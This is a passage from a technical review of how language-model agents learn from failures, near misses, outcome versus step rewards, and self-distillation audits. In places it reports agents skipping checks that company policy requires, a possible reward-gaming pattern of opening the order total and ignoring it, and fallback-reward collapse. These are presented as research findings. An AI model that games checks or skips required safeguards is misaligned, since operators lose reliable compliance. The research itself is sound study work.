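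The $52 order is a good near miss if the agent can compare it with an otherwise identical order for $48. An order for the wrong part at $520 would be much less useful, because it has more than one thing wrong with it. But Winston's program had a teacher who chose the examples and could already describe contact and support. A model's own sampled attempts usually differ from one another in many ways at once.

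Neural networks also lack a separate rule that training can edit. The pairs that would have taught Winston's program the most can be the most dangerous to use in DPO, because of the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found.

### Near misses as warnings of rare violations

Near misses in the other sense, attempts that almost broke a limit, are useful when violations are too rare to learn from directly. If an agent overspends once in 10,000 attempts, about 90% of batches of 1,000 attempts contain no violations, so the multiplier would usually fall after a batch, even if the true violation rate were ten times the allowed rate. A trainer would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

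Now suppose the agent forgets to check the total before paying in one attempt out of 100. A batch of 1,000 attempts contains about ten of these near misses, which the model can learn from. If one forgotten check in 100 leads to overspending, and overspending has no other cause, forgotten checks account for the whole violation rate of one in 10,000. Halving the number of forgotten checks would then halve the violations.

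This works only if near misses and violations share causes. If the overspending came from delivery charges that suppliers add after checkout, the agent could check the total every time and overspend just as often. Training might also break the link between checking and staying within budget, because an agent that loses reward for skipping the check could learn to open the page with the total and ignore the total. A separate question is whether penalising the violations that training catches changes behaviour elsewhere.

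Near misses of this kind are common in customer-service agents. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) found that in 8% to 17% of the airline-task attempts that changed a record, the agent reached the right result without making a check that company policy required. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which counts individual actions, found that in successful attempts by a standard agent, 25.4% of the changes to airline records and 47.6% of those to retail records lacked a required look-up. These rates depend on the rules that define a required look-up, and they don't show how often a skipped check leads to a real violation.

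Pass-or-fail scoring gives all these attempts the full reward of 1, so it reinforces the skipped check. A reward based on the margin would also be misleading, because an agent that checks the total and pays $49.90 has done nothing wrong, while one that pays $30 without checking may overspend next time. The important quantity is how likely the same behaviour is to break the limit, which a safety critic tries to estimate.

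Someone also has to detect the violations before training can use them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes booking tools that accept any correctly formatted command, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable reservation without getting an error. On the airline tasks it studied, 78% of observed failures were silent and left the database in the wrong state. *Willful Disobedience* presents AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the record of each attempt against them. A program can easily compare a total with $50, but a rule such as "verify the customer's claim" needs a judge like AgentPex, which can make mistakes.

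### Grading failures by how bad they are

Some methods keep a single score but give different failures different values. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, grade each attempt on whether it finished the task and on the quality of its process, based on its length, invalid actions, repeated loops and the position of the first error. The method uses these grades to choose which lessons from past attempts an agent should store and reuse, while the model's weights stay fixed. Across household, shopping and science tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average success rate of 85.3% with this method, compared with 80.8% with the best earlier one.

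Progress is a reasonable measure when a failure does no harm, but it can rank a violation above a harmless failure. If the purchasing agent does everything right until it pays $52, its first error comes very late, so it scores higher than an agent that gives up early after a bad search and costs the workshop nothing.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades outcomes by harm instead. A success scores 1, an error scores 0, and a safe fallback scores a value c in between. For the purchasing agent, the fallback would be reporting that it found nothing under $50. The agent should then attempt the order only if its chance of success exceeds c.

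Partial credit can teach a model to stop short of success. Early in training, a model with a 10% chance of success gets more reward by always taking a fallback worth 0.4, but then it never gets the practice it needs to improve. Arora and colleagues saw this in a maze where the agent could walk to a goal or a nearby safe square. With the reward for the safe square, c, set to 0.4, both GRPO and the similar method RLOO soon produced agents that always chose the safe square. With RLOO, every value of c they tried from 0.3 upwards led to this collapse, while at 0.1 the agent stopped using the fallback. Once an agent almost always falls back, it produces too few other outcomes for the policy gradient to correct it. Cursor's Composer had a milder version of this problem when it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

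To prevent the collapse, Arora and colleagues change the objective to

$$J = (1-c)\,\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of an error. As success becomes rare, log p_S falls without limit, so the pressure to succeed grows. In practice, the method divides a weight of 1 − c among the successes in a group and a weight of c among all attempts that avoided an error. The table shows the resulting advantages for a group of eight with c = 0.5, leaving out a small smoothing term.

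| Outcome | Attempts | Advantage with plain partial credit | Advantage with the new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | +0.69 | +0.50 |
| Fallback | 3 | +0.19 | 0 |
| Error | 4 | −0.31 | −0.13 |

Plain partial credit makes the fallbacks in this group more likely. The new objective reinforces the success and neither rewards nor penalises the fallbacks. If a group contains no success, the method can still favour fallbacks over errors, but it can't teach the model to solve the problem.

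On AIME mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time when its prompt told it always to attempt an answer, and 8.9% when its prompt told it to be careful. The model had trained with both prompts, each with its own value of c. The careful prompt also lowered its success rate by 3.1 percentage points. Since the model can't have solved more than 20.9% of the problems when told always to attempt an answer, it lost at least one success in seven.

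The result on Minesweeper is more impressive. The agent succeeds if it reveals every safe square, makes an error if it hits a mine, and falls back if it avoids the mines without finishing. With no credit for falling back, it won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With c = 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Without the credit, errors became much more common late in the game, when a risky guess might still win and a safe move earned nothing. Plain partial credit with the same value of c again produced an agent that always fell back.

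Arora and colleagues haven't tested the method on coding agents or other long tasks, where a safe fallback may be harder to define. For example, an agent that has already paid for a part would have to cancel the order, because stopping wouldn't undo the purchase.

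## Whether the missing information is needed in theory

A single verdict carries at most one bit, but a learner can collect many verdicts. Theorists ask how many more attempts it needs when it sees only a final score instead of a score for every step. Some theorems show that it needs only a modest multiple of the attempts, while others show that the number of extra attempts can grow exponentially with the length of each attempt. The theorems make different assumptions about how the score depends on the steps and how often good attempts occur.

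### Splitting a total into steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove the result most favourable to outcome rewards. They consider stored attempts in which every step earned some reward but the record shows only the total. Their method searches a set of candidate reward functions, $\mathcal{R}$, for the one whose step rewards add up most nearly to the recorded totals:

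$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

Here τ is an attempt of H steps, R is its total, and s_h and a_h are the state and action at step h. The trainer fits this on half the data and uses it to fill in step rewards for the other half. Any offline method that requires step rewards can then use the result.

Suppose an errand consists of choosing supplier A or B and then delivery C or D. The stored attempts scored 0.5 for A with C, 0.7 for A with D, and 0.3 for B with C. Changing the delivery from C to D adds 0.2, so B with D should score 0.5, although nobody has tried it. There is more than one way to split these totals between supplier and delivery, since A could be worth 0.5 and C nothing, or A 0.3 and C 0.2. But both splits predict the same four totals, so either can be used to choose between the combinations.

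This works only if the stored attempts include the steps that a better policy would take. Theorists call this coverage, and measure it for whole attempts or for single steps:

$$C_{\text{attempt}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\text{off}}(\tau)}, \qquad C_{\text{step}} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}_h(s,a)}$$

where d^π is how often policy π produces an attempt or a step, and d^off is how often it appears in the stored data. Smaller numbers mean better coverage. Suppose an attempt has 20 steps with 10 options each, earlier choices don't affect later states, and the stored attempts chose at random. A policy that always makes the same 20 choices produces one particular attempt every time, while the data contain it once in 10^20. C_attempt is therefore 10^20. But each of its steps appears in a tenth of the stored attempts, so C_step is only 10.

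Jia and colleagues' error bound depends on the smaller number:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the error in the estimated value of policy π. On the right, n is the number of stored attempts, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Halving the error requires four times as many attempts. If attempts are twice as long, keeping the same error requires up to eight times as many. The bound assumes that the total reward for each attempt lies between 0 and 1 and that the true reward function is among the candidates.

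Jia and colleagues show that when many stored attempts pass through the same state, errors in the step rewards that cancel out in those attempts can't add up to much in new ones. The stored attempts reach that state by different routes and continue from it in different ways. If the errors varied from route to route, no single continuation could cancel them all, and the mismatch would show up in the totals.

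### Why pass or fail is different

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data a learner needs when it sees only each attempt's overall score. When the score is a sum over steps, the learner needs more data by a factor of H, the number of steps per attempt, and no method can avoid this. But if an attempt scores 1 only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^H stored attempts, even when those attempts cover the possible steps well and the environment responds predictably.

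Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with two options, one of them right, and the choices in the stored attempts were random. C_step is 2, which is excellent. If the score is the number of right choices, twenty-odd attempts are usually enough to work out every right choice. If the score is 1 only when all 20 choices are right, about one attempt in a million succeeds, and each failure rules out one of 1,048,576 combinations.

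A pass-or-fail score can still be written as a sum over steps if the state records whether every step so far was right and the last step receives the whole reward. Jia and colleagues' theorem then applies, but the stored attempts must cover the state "19 right so far", which random choices almost never reach. This raises C_step to about a million, so the difficulty remains but now comes from the coverage instead of the score.

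Language models have this problem because their state is all the text so far. The state at the last step therefore contains the whole attempt, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of coverage essentially coincide in this case. Their theorem therefore guarantees much less for a chain of reasoning than its headline suggests. The problem may be less severe for agents, because many attempts can pass through the same state. For example, the contents of a shopping basket don't depend on the order in which the agent read the suppliers' pages.

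### A safe score for each step

Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by how much it changed the chance of success (its advantage), rather than by the chance of success after the step (its Q-value). Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy is a sound step reward, while a Q-function may not be.

The counterexample can be described as a shopping trip in which the agent first chooses shop B or shop C, then chooses one of two deals there. The deals at B are worth 1 and 0, and those at C are worth 2/3 and 1/2. The policy that supplies the continuations goes to B and always takes the worse deal.

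| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, better deal | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, worse deal | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, better deal | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, worse deal | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent trained on Q-values would go to C and end up with 2/3 instead of 1. The Q-value for choosing C already includes the 1/2 that the continuation would earn there, and the next step counts it again. Advantages avoid the double counting. Over a whole attempt, their expected sum equals the true value of the agent's policy minus the value of the continuing policy. The continuing policy's value is the same for every agent, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best, although the theorem doesn't guarantee quick learning.

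### Exploring with only a final score

A learner that makes its own attempts can go looking for the steps it lacks. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that outcome rewards are enough for this when a quantity called coverability is small. Coverability is the best step coverage that any possible dataset could offer for all the policies under consideration, so it belongs to the task and not to the data. The number of attempts grows roughly as

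$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. That is about a factor of H more than a comparable method needs with step rewards.

A learner that explores can get stuck on a worse option if it doesn't know how the reward is split between steps, though this was harmless in the delivery example. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, the first step always earns 0.20 and the second earns 0.20 for option 1 or 0.19 for option 2. A learner that has tried only option 2 has seen totals of 0.39. Those totals also fit a false account in which the first step earns nothing and the second earns 0.38 for option 1 or 0.39 for option 2. Option 2 then looks better, so the learner keeps choosing it and never discovers that option 1 earns a total of 0.40. Chen and colleagues' method avoids this by fitting rewards and long-term values together and favouring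 optimistic estimates, which leads it to try option 1.

Chen and colleagues also construct a task in which outcome rewards are exponentially worse. The agent picks a direction in a space with d dimensions, and one hidden direction is right. Let x measure how closely the agent's choice matches it, with x = 1 for the right direction and at most 2/3 for every other candidate. The two steps then earn

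$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\max(0,\, x - \tfrac{2}{3}) + x + 1\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - x)$$

| Match x | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

With step rewards, the learner can tell from the second column of rewards how close the agent is to the right direction, so it needs only a number of attempts that grows as d², where d is the number of dimensions. If it sees only the total reward, the two clues cancel and every wrong direction looks the same. The learner then has to try directions until it finds the right one, and the number of possible directions grows exponentially with d. With 100 dimensions, there can be more than 600 million.

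This doesn't contradict the positive result, because each direction leads to its own state, which makes coverability enormous. The exact cancellation is contrived and will rarely occur in real tasks, but pass-or-fail verdicts are common and hide partial progress just as thoroughly.

### Twenty choices among ten options

Language models don't start from random guesses. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies how much a model's starting point matters. In the paper's setting, each prompt has exactly one right answer, which is N tokens long, with k options for each token.

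A problem that requires 20 choices, each among 10 options, has 10^20 possible answers. A learner with no prior knowledge that can check only finished answers may have to try them all. At a billion answers a second, that would take over 3,000 years. If a checker approves each choice before the learner moves on, the learner needs at most 10 guesses per choice, or 200 in all.

Using a base model changes the comparison. In the table, this model is assumed to have the same chance of picking the right option at every step and to sample independently each time.

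| Chance of the right option | Average attempts until a whole answer is right | Average guesses if each choice is checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^20 | 200 |
| 50% | about 1 million | 40 |
| 70% | about 1,250 | 29 |
| 90% | 8 | 22 |

Each whole attempt contains 20 choices, so the step checks reduce the number of choices by a factor of about seven at 90% and about half a million at 50%.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem has the same shape. If the base model writes the right answer with probability at least α, a form of policy gradient reaches an error rate of ε after about

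$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

checks of finished answers, ignoring logarithms. The margin γ measures how clearly the model's internal features separate right tokens from wrong ones. The term 1/α is the cost of finding successes, and 1/ε is the cost of learning from enough prompts. In the worst case, no method that sees only outcomes can do much better.

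Across many prompts, the hardest ones determine how many attempts the learner needs. To get the error rate below 5%, it has to succeed on prompts around the fifth percentile of α (the paper's term for this value is the likelihood quantile). If the base model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering those prompts correctly, 1/α is a trillion. In the worst case, 1/α is k^N, the number of possible answers. Changing the pretraining method can't remove this base-model barrier in general, because any method can leave the quantile near 1/k^N when there are too few examples to reach the target error directly. Checking every token replaces k^N with N × k.

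In a small experiment that illustrates the barrier, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu trained a simple model to write 128 tokens, each with 32 options, for 32 kinds of prompt. On four kinds, the base model's chance of a right answer was below one in a trillion. After 4,000 updates of 1,024 attempts each, outcome rewards had improved none of the four, while step rewards had raised their average. The failure of outcome rewards was almost inevitable, since each kind of prompt received only about 128,000 attempts.

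In these theorems, the outcome-based update is the basic policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, so a failed attempt doesn't change the model. The good results for outcome rewards therefore don't come from learning from failures. The barrier, however, applies to every learner that receives only verdicts, including one that penalises its failures or keeps a list of them, because a failed answer rules out only one possibility in 10^20. Negative sample reinforcement can't overcome this barrier, but an error message might, because it gives more information than a verdict.

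Scores that vary smoothly between answers help only partly. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies rewards that depend on a limited number of known features, so the score of one answer gives information about the scores of others. A learner may then need few scored answers even if the base model almost never writes a good one. But it must still find the answers worth scoring, and the number of samples it draws from the model grows as coverage gets worse, up to a limit set by how far training may move the model. Under further assumptions, a learner that explores token by token needs coverage only of single tokens.

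### Whether outcome training can supply the step checker

Trainers could avoid paying for step labels if outcome training taught a model to judge steps by itself. Fan and colleagues, whose judge learned to find mistakes in mathematics from final verdicts alone, also give a theoretical account of when this should happen:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information that the judge's written reasoning Z adds about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model's initial reading R provides. D is the true verdict on the solution, and P_e is how often the judge gets it wrong. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty about the verdict before any reasoning, the second is the uncertainty left by the judge's errors, and the third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if one knew which steps were right.

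In mathematics the third term, the uncertainty about the verdict that remains once the step labels are known, is usually small. If both verdicts are equally likely at the start (1 bit), the judge is wrong 5% of the time (0.29 bits) and the third term is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.61 bits of information about the steps. For an agent that may have failed by omitting an action, the judge's error rate might be 20% (0.72 bits) and the third term 0.4 bits. With the first term still at 1 bit, the bound is below zero, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps. The bound also weakens if the model can guess the verdict from a shortcut, and a model that reasons poorly may not turn the information it has into accurate labels.

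Even at its strongest, the bound guarantees at most the one bit of information in a verdict, which usually isn't enough to locate the first mistake in a long solution. A judge could satisfy the inequality by detecting that a solution contains a mistake without locating it. The evidence that such judges can locate mistakes comes only from the experiments.

### Which assumption decides the matter

For text, the results on stored attempts and on the base model largely agree. If a prompt has one right answer and the best policy always writes it, the coverage coefficient at the last token is exactly 1/α. Assuming good coverage therefore means assuming that right answers already turn up reasonably often, and the base-model barrier applies when they don't. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call their barrier computational rather than statistical, because a learner may be able to estimate the reward function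 from stored totals and still face an impossible search for the answer that earns the reward.

Whether a learner needs the missing information therefore depends on coverage. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, theory gives no strong reason to require step rewards, though they may save a lot of computation. If it succeeds once in a trillion, the learner needs step rewards or some other information beyond whether each attempt passed. The exception is when the score is a sum over steps that many attempts share, but pass-or-fail scores on text don't have that form.

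The exponential figures are worst cases for simplified models. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu train only the last layer of the network, while ordinary training can also change the features. Foster and colleagues make a similar simplification and cite some evidence that later training of deep models behaves this way, but they offer the simplification only as a starting point. Real tasks often accept many different answers, which raises α. Practice on easier problems may also raise α on harder ones, which a worst-case bound does not account for.

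The theorem for step rewards is idealised in the other direction, because it assumes a checker that never errs. Suppose that in the 20-choice problem the checker wrongly accepts 10% of wrong options but never rejects a right one. A learner that tries the options in random order then gets all 20 choices right about once in 5,300 runs, which is far worse than 200 guesses but still far better than 10^20. This assumes that the errors are random and that a reliable final check catches the bad runs. If the checker accepts the same wrong option every time, further runs don't help, and training will reinforce the mistake.

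Learned checkers fall well short of this ideal. Fan and colleagues' best judge on agent tasks found the first mistake 61% of the time in multi-step question answering, but only 41% of the time on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants.

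## Whether the gains come from the failures themselves

A model that almost never succeeds needs more information than pass-or-fail verdicts provide, but a method that supplies more information doesn't necessarily use it. Suppose a trainer shows the purchasing agent's teacher a record of the correct $48 order, and after self-distillation the agent completes more orders. The record may have helped, but at least four other explanations could account for the improvement, and each needs its own control.

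| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The test reuses the training problems | Test on new problems and new subjects |
| Training brings out a skill the model already had | Repeat the training without the extra information |
| The method had more data or compute | Give the rival method as many attempts, updates and passes through the data |
| Any extra text would have helped | Swap in a solution or critique from another problem |

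Such controls have weakened the case for AgentHER and REDI but strengthened the case for relabelling on Xu, Jiang and colleagues' robot. Researchers have audited self-distillation most thoroughly, partly because the trainer can run most of these controls just by changing the teacher's input.

### New problems and new subjects

Hübotter and colleagues had used the same 131 programming problems to train and to test SDPO. Adhinarta and colleagues split these problems in half and trained three models on one half for 200 updates, with four runs per model. The table shows the change in the share of problems solved, in percentage points.

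| Model | SDPO, training problems, same tests | SDPO, training problems, new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Most of SDPO's gain on the training problems carried over to unit tests the model hadn't seen. Adhinarta and colleagues suggest this is because a program that passes half of a problem's tests is usually correct and so passes the rest. Holding back tests, as the original experiment did, therefore can't show whether a model has become better at programming or has memorised the answers to particular problems. On new problems, GRPO improved all three models, while SDPO improved none. The SDPO-trained models also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each training problem, which is consistent with memorisation.

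The original comparison also stopped early. On the training problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.6% after 80 updates with SDPO and 43.8% with GRPO, but after 200 updates GRPO was ahead, at 50.9% against 48.9%. (With Olmo, SDPO stayed ahead on the training problems throughout.)

Each half contains only about 65 problems, so GRPO's gains are just two or three problems, and −0.5 is no real change. Training on so few problems also makes memorisation more likely. The retest shows that SDPO's score on these problems was poor evidence of better programming, but SDPO might do better with thousands of problems.

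The science and tool-use results had a different weakness. The original experiments tested on new questions, but only from the subject the model was trained on. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five. The table shows accuracy in percent, and its last two columns show the average change on the other four subjects in percentage points.

| Trained on | Before | SDPO | GRPO | SDPO, other subjects | GRPO, other subjects |
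|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

By the end of training, the two methods performed about equally well on average in the subject they were trained on, although SDPO usually got there sooner. But SDPO seriously harmed performance on other tasks. After training on physics, the model's accuracy at tool use fell from 57.9% to 12.5% on average, though this varied widely between runs. Someone who needs a model only for chemistry might still choose SDPO.

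### A teacher without the solution

OPSD, a close relative of SDPO, gives the teacher a worked solution to the problem instead of feedback on the attempt. The original paper reported gains in competition mathematics. But the teacher in those experiments also had the advantage of running in Qwen3's thinking mode, while the student trained with thinking switched off.

Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two advantages separately. The table shows the students' average accuracy, in percent, on three competitions with thinking off. The teacher always had thinking on, and only the solution in its prompt changed.

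| Model | Before training | Solution to the problem | Solution to another problem | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.1 | 19.5 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.0 | 45.8 | 46.1 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.3 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.8 | 50.8 | 52.1 | 55.7 |

Giving the teacher a solution to the wrong problem worked as well as giving it the right one at every model size. When thinking was turned off for the teacher as well as the student, Qwen3-8B scored between 19% and 21% whatever the teacher read. So the student was mostly learning to think at length in a mode where it normally doesn't. Many of the trained students' answers also contained an extra marker closing a thinking block that was already closed.

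The results for the two smaller models show why the swapped solution is a necessary control. Removing the solution lowered their scores by 7 and 11 points, but an irrelevant solution did just as well as the original. At those sizes, the teacher benefited from having any solution in its prompt, relevant or not. A researcher who had only tested removing the solution would have credited its content.

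### Which way the updates point

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the training updates themselves. If J is the expected reward on new problems, a small step of size η in direction g changes it by approximately

$$J(\theta + \eta g) - J(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta J(\theta),\, g\rangle$$

The step helps if g points in broadly the same direction as the gradient of J. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They estimated the gradient of J by running GRPO's calculation on the new problems.

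On programming, GRPO's updates from the training problems had similarities of 0.12, 0.07 and 0.42 for the three models, while SDPO's had −0.17, 0.01 and 0.06. In mathematics, all 24 OPSD variants on Qwen3 models had negative similarities. The self-distillation updates hardly varied between runs, while GRPO's varied a lot. Self-distillation therefore gives the steady signal its supporters promise, but that signal doesn't point towards more reward on new problems.

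The similarity scores are weaker evidence than the accuracy results. They are measured against a GRPO gradient, which may favour GRPO, and they describe only a tiny step from the starting model. OPSD with a thinking teacher had a similarity of −0.16 on Qwen3-8B, but it raised the model's accuracy without thinking from 19.3% to 33.1%.

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, used a finer yardstick and got a more favourable answer. At points where an attempt could branch, they ran up to 100 continuations from each likely next token to estimate its chance of success. The best direction for the logit of token j is then

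$$g_j = \pi_j\,(q_j - \bar q)$$

where π_j is the token's probability, q_j is the chance of success after it, and q̄ is the average chance over all the tokens. They compared this direction with the teacher's push at the same point. Five of their eight teachers were the student itself with solutions in view, and three were larger models.

The average similarity was slightly positive, about 0.03 on yes-or-no reading questions, but it varied enormously from token to token. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it was 0.058 on failed attempts and 0.001 on successful ones, and it was also higher on failures for a smaller model. When an attempt is already going well, the teacher has little to correct and mostly favors different wording. The difference between failures and successes supports applying self-distillation mainly to failures, although the models were very small and the researchers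 did not use the result to train a model.

Adding a wrong solution to the teacher's prompt beside the correct one lowered the similarity on the reading questions from 0.047 to 0.019 for the smaller model and from 0.028 to 0.002 for the larger one. Showing both solutions worked best on the two harder of four competition problems, but two problems are too few to support a conclusion.

### From the solution to the student

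Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, used Qwen3 models of three sizes to study at which of four stages a worked solution gets lost between teacher and student. The teacher has to be able to use the solution (source), the teacher's token probabilities have to reflect it usefully (encoding), the student has to learn from those probabilities (transmission), and the student has to apply what it learned when working alone (expression).

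The teacher can use the solution. The table gives the share of the teacher's answers that were correct, both on problems the model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts and when the teacher continued from an attempt that already contained a mistake.

| Model | Hard problems, no solution | Hard problems, another problem's solution | Hard problems, right solution | After a mistake, no solution | After a mistake, another problem's solution | After a mistake, right solution |
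|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 2.9 | 1.1 | 40.5 | 48.5 | 41.5 | 74.5 |
| 4B | 1.1 | 1.7 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 88.5 |
| 8B | 0.0 | 1.4 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 88.5 |

The content clearly mattered here. Some of the success came from copying, since a third of the improved answers to the hard problems closely reproduced the supplied solution.

Recognising the mistake was much harder. Qiu and Agarwal gave each teacher 200 pairs of partial attempts, with a correct beginning and a longer version containing an error in each pair, and asked whether each attempt was correct so far. With the solution in view, the teachers flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty versions, and the two larger models flagged fewer with the solution than without it. The researchers counted unreadable replies as wrong, which lowers the scores somewhat, but they would be low even without this rule. A teacher that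 has the solution could therefore produce the right answer without noticing what was wrong with the failed attempt.

At the encoding stage, the solution changed the teacher's token probabilities at every model size, but not in a consistently useful way. If the probabilities reflected correctness, the teacher would disagree with the student more on wrong attempts than on right ones. In most settings, its disagreement distinguished wrong attempts from right ones little better than chance. Qiu and Agarwal also used the teacher's probabilities to choose among four continuations just before a mistake. Compared with the student's own choice, this raised the success rate by 5.7 points for the smallest model and made no clear difference for the other two.

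In the transmission tests, the student improved with a thinking teacher, but the teacher usually didn't need to see the solution. After 100 updates, students whose teachers saw only the problem scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher at the three sizes than those whose teachers also saw the solution, although the smallest gap could be chance. Adhinarta and colleagues had instead found that the solution helped by 11 points at 4 billion parameters. The results may differ partly because Adhinarta's team reported each method's best checkpoint, while Qiu and Agarwal measured after a fixed number of updates, by which time a small early lead for the solution had reversed.

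One variant did benefit from the solutions. Purified OPSD discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone, and keeps the target close to the original model. Qiu and Agarwal ran it with thinking mode on for both teacher and student. A teacher without a solution is then identical to the student and produces no update, so no gain can come from a difference in thinking mode. After 100 updates, models trained with Purified OPSD scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models, while those trained with standard OPSD scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them.

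For the expression stage, the teacher wrote corrections to mistakes in the student's attempts, and the student trained on them. The student became better at predicting the corrections, but no better at recovering from a mistake on its own than with standard OPSD. Training only on corrections also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on five competitions by 7.3 points. This pilot used only 25 test questions for one model and 20 for the other, and the models could already solve most of them, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

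### Finding the mistake

In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) think the main problem is that the teacher only assigns probabilities to an attempt and never writes anything. Finding a mistake means comparing the attempt with the solution step by step, which assigning probabilities doesn't require.

They tested the idea on logic puzzles and mathematics problems in which other models had marked the mistaken sentences. For each token y_t in a failed attempt, they measured how much some extra text b changed its log-probability:

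$$\Delta_t(b) = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, b, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If b helps correct a mistake, this value should be negative just after the mistake begins to take hold. They also measured how far the whole next-token distribution shifted. The shift should be largest near the mistake.

Any solution-like text might shift the probabilities, so the researchers paired every measurement with a placebo. The placebo for a solution was a similarly long solution to a different problem, and the placebo for a critique was a critique of an attempt at a different problem. The researchers subtracted the placebo's effect, then compared the 20 tokens after the first mistake with similar stretches after sound sentences in the same attempt. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B in standard deviations. A useful signal has a positive shift and a negative correction.

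| Extra text | Puzzles, shift | Puzzles, correction | Harder mathematics, shift | Harder mathematics, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.78 | −0.54 |
| Critique by the model itself | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.07 |

When the teacher was given the solution, its token probabilities barely changed at the mistake, and sometimes the wrong tokens became more likely. When it was given a strong critique, the wrong tokens became less likely, and the change occurred at the mistake. GPT-5.2 had also helped decide which sentences counted as mistakes, which could have biased the results in favor of its critiques. But on ProcessBench, where people had marked the first wrong step, solutions again failed to produce a useful signal, while critiques still located that step.

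Each critique quoted the faulty sentence and gave a reason. Maniparambil and colleagues removed one part at a time and found that the quotation contributed most to locating the mistake, while the reason contributed most to correcting it. For the $52 order, "ordered the $52 part" would point the teacher to the right step, and "the limit was $50" would show it which way to change.

However, writing a good critique is a separate skill, and the critics differed in it even though all of them saw the correct solution. GPT-5.2 quoted text within five sentences of a real mistake in 57% to 67% of failed attempts, Qwen3-8B in 22% to 27%, and Qwen3-1.7B in 18% to 21% of its own failed attempts. A critic could list up to five errors, so some of Qwen3-1.7B's hits may be luck. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B marked several of the student's steps as errors and then explained that each was correct.

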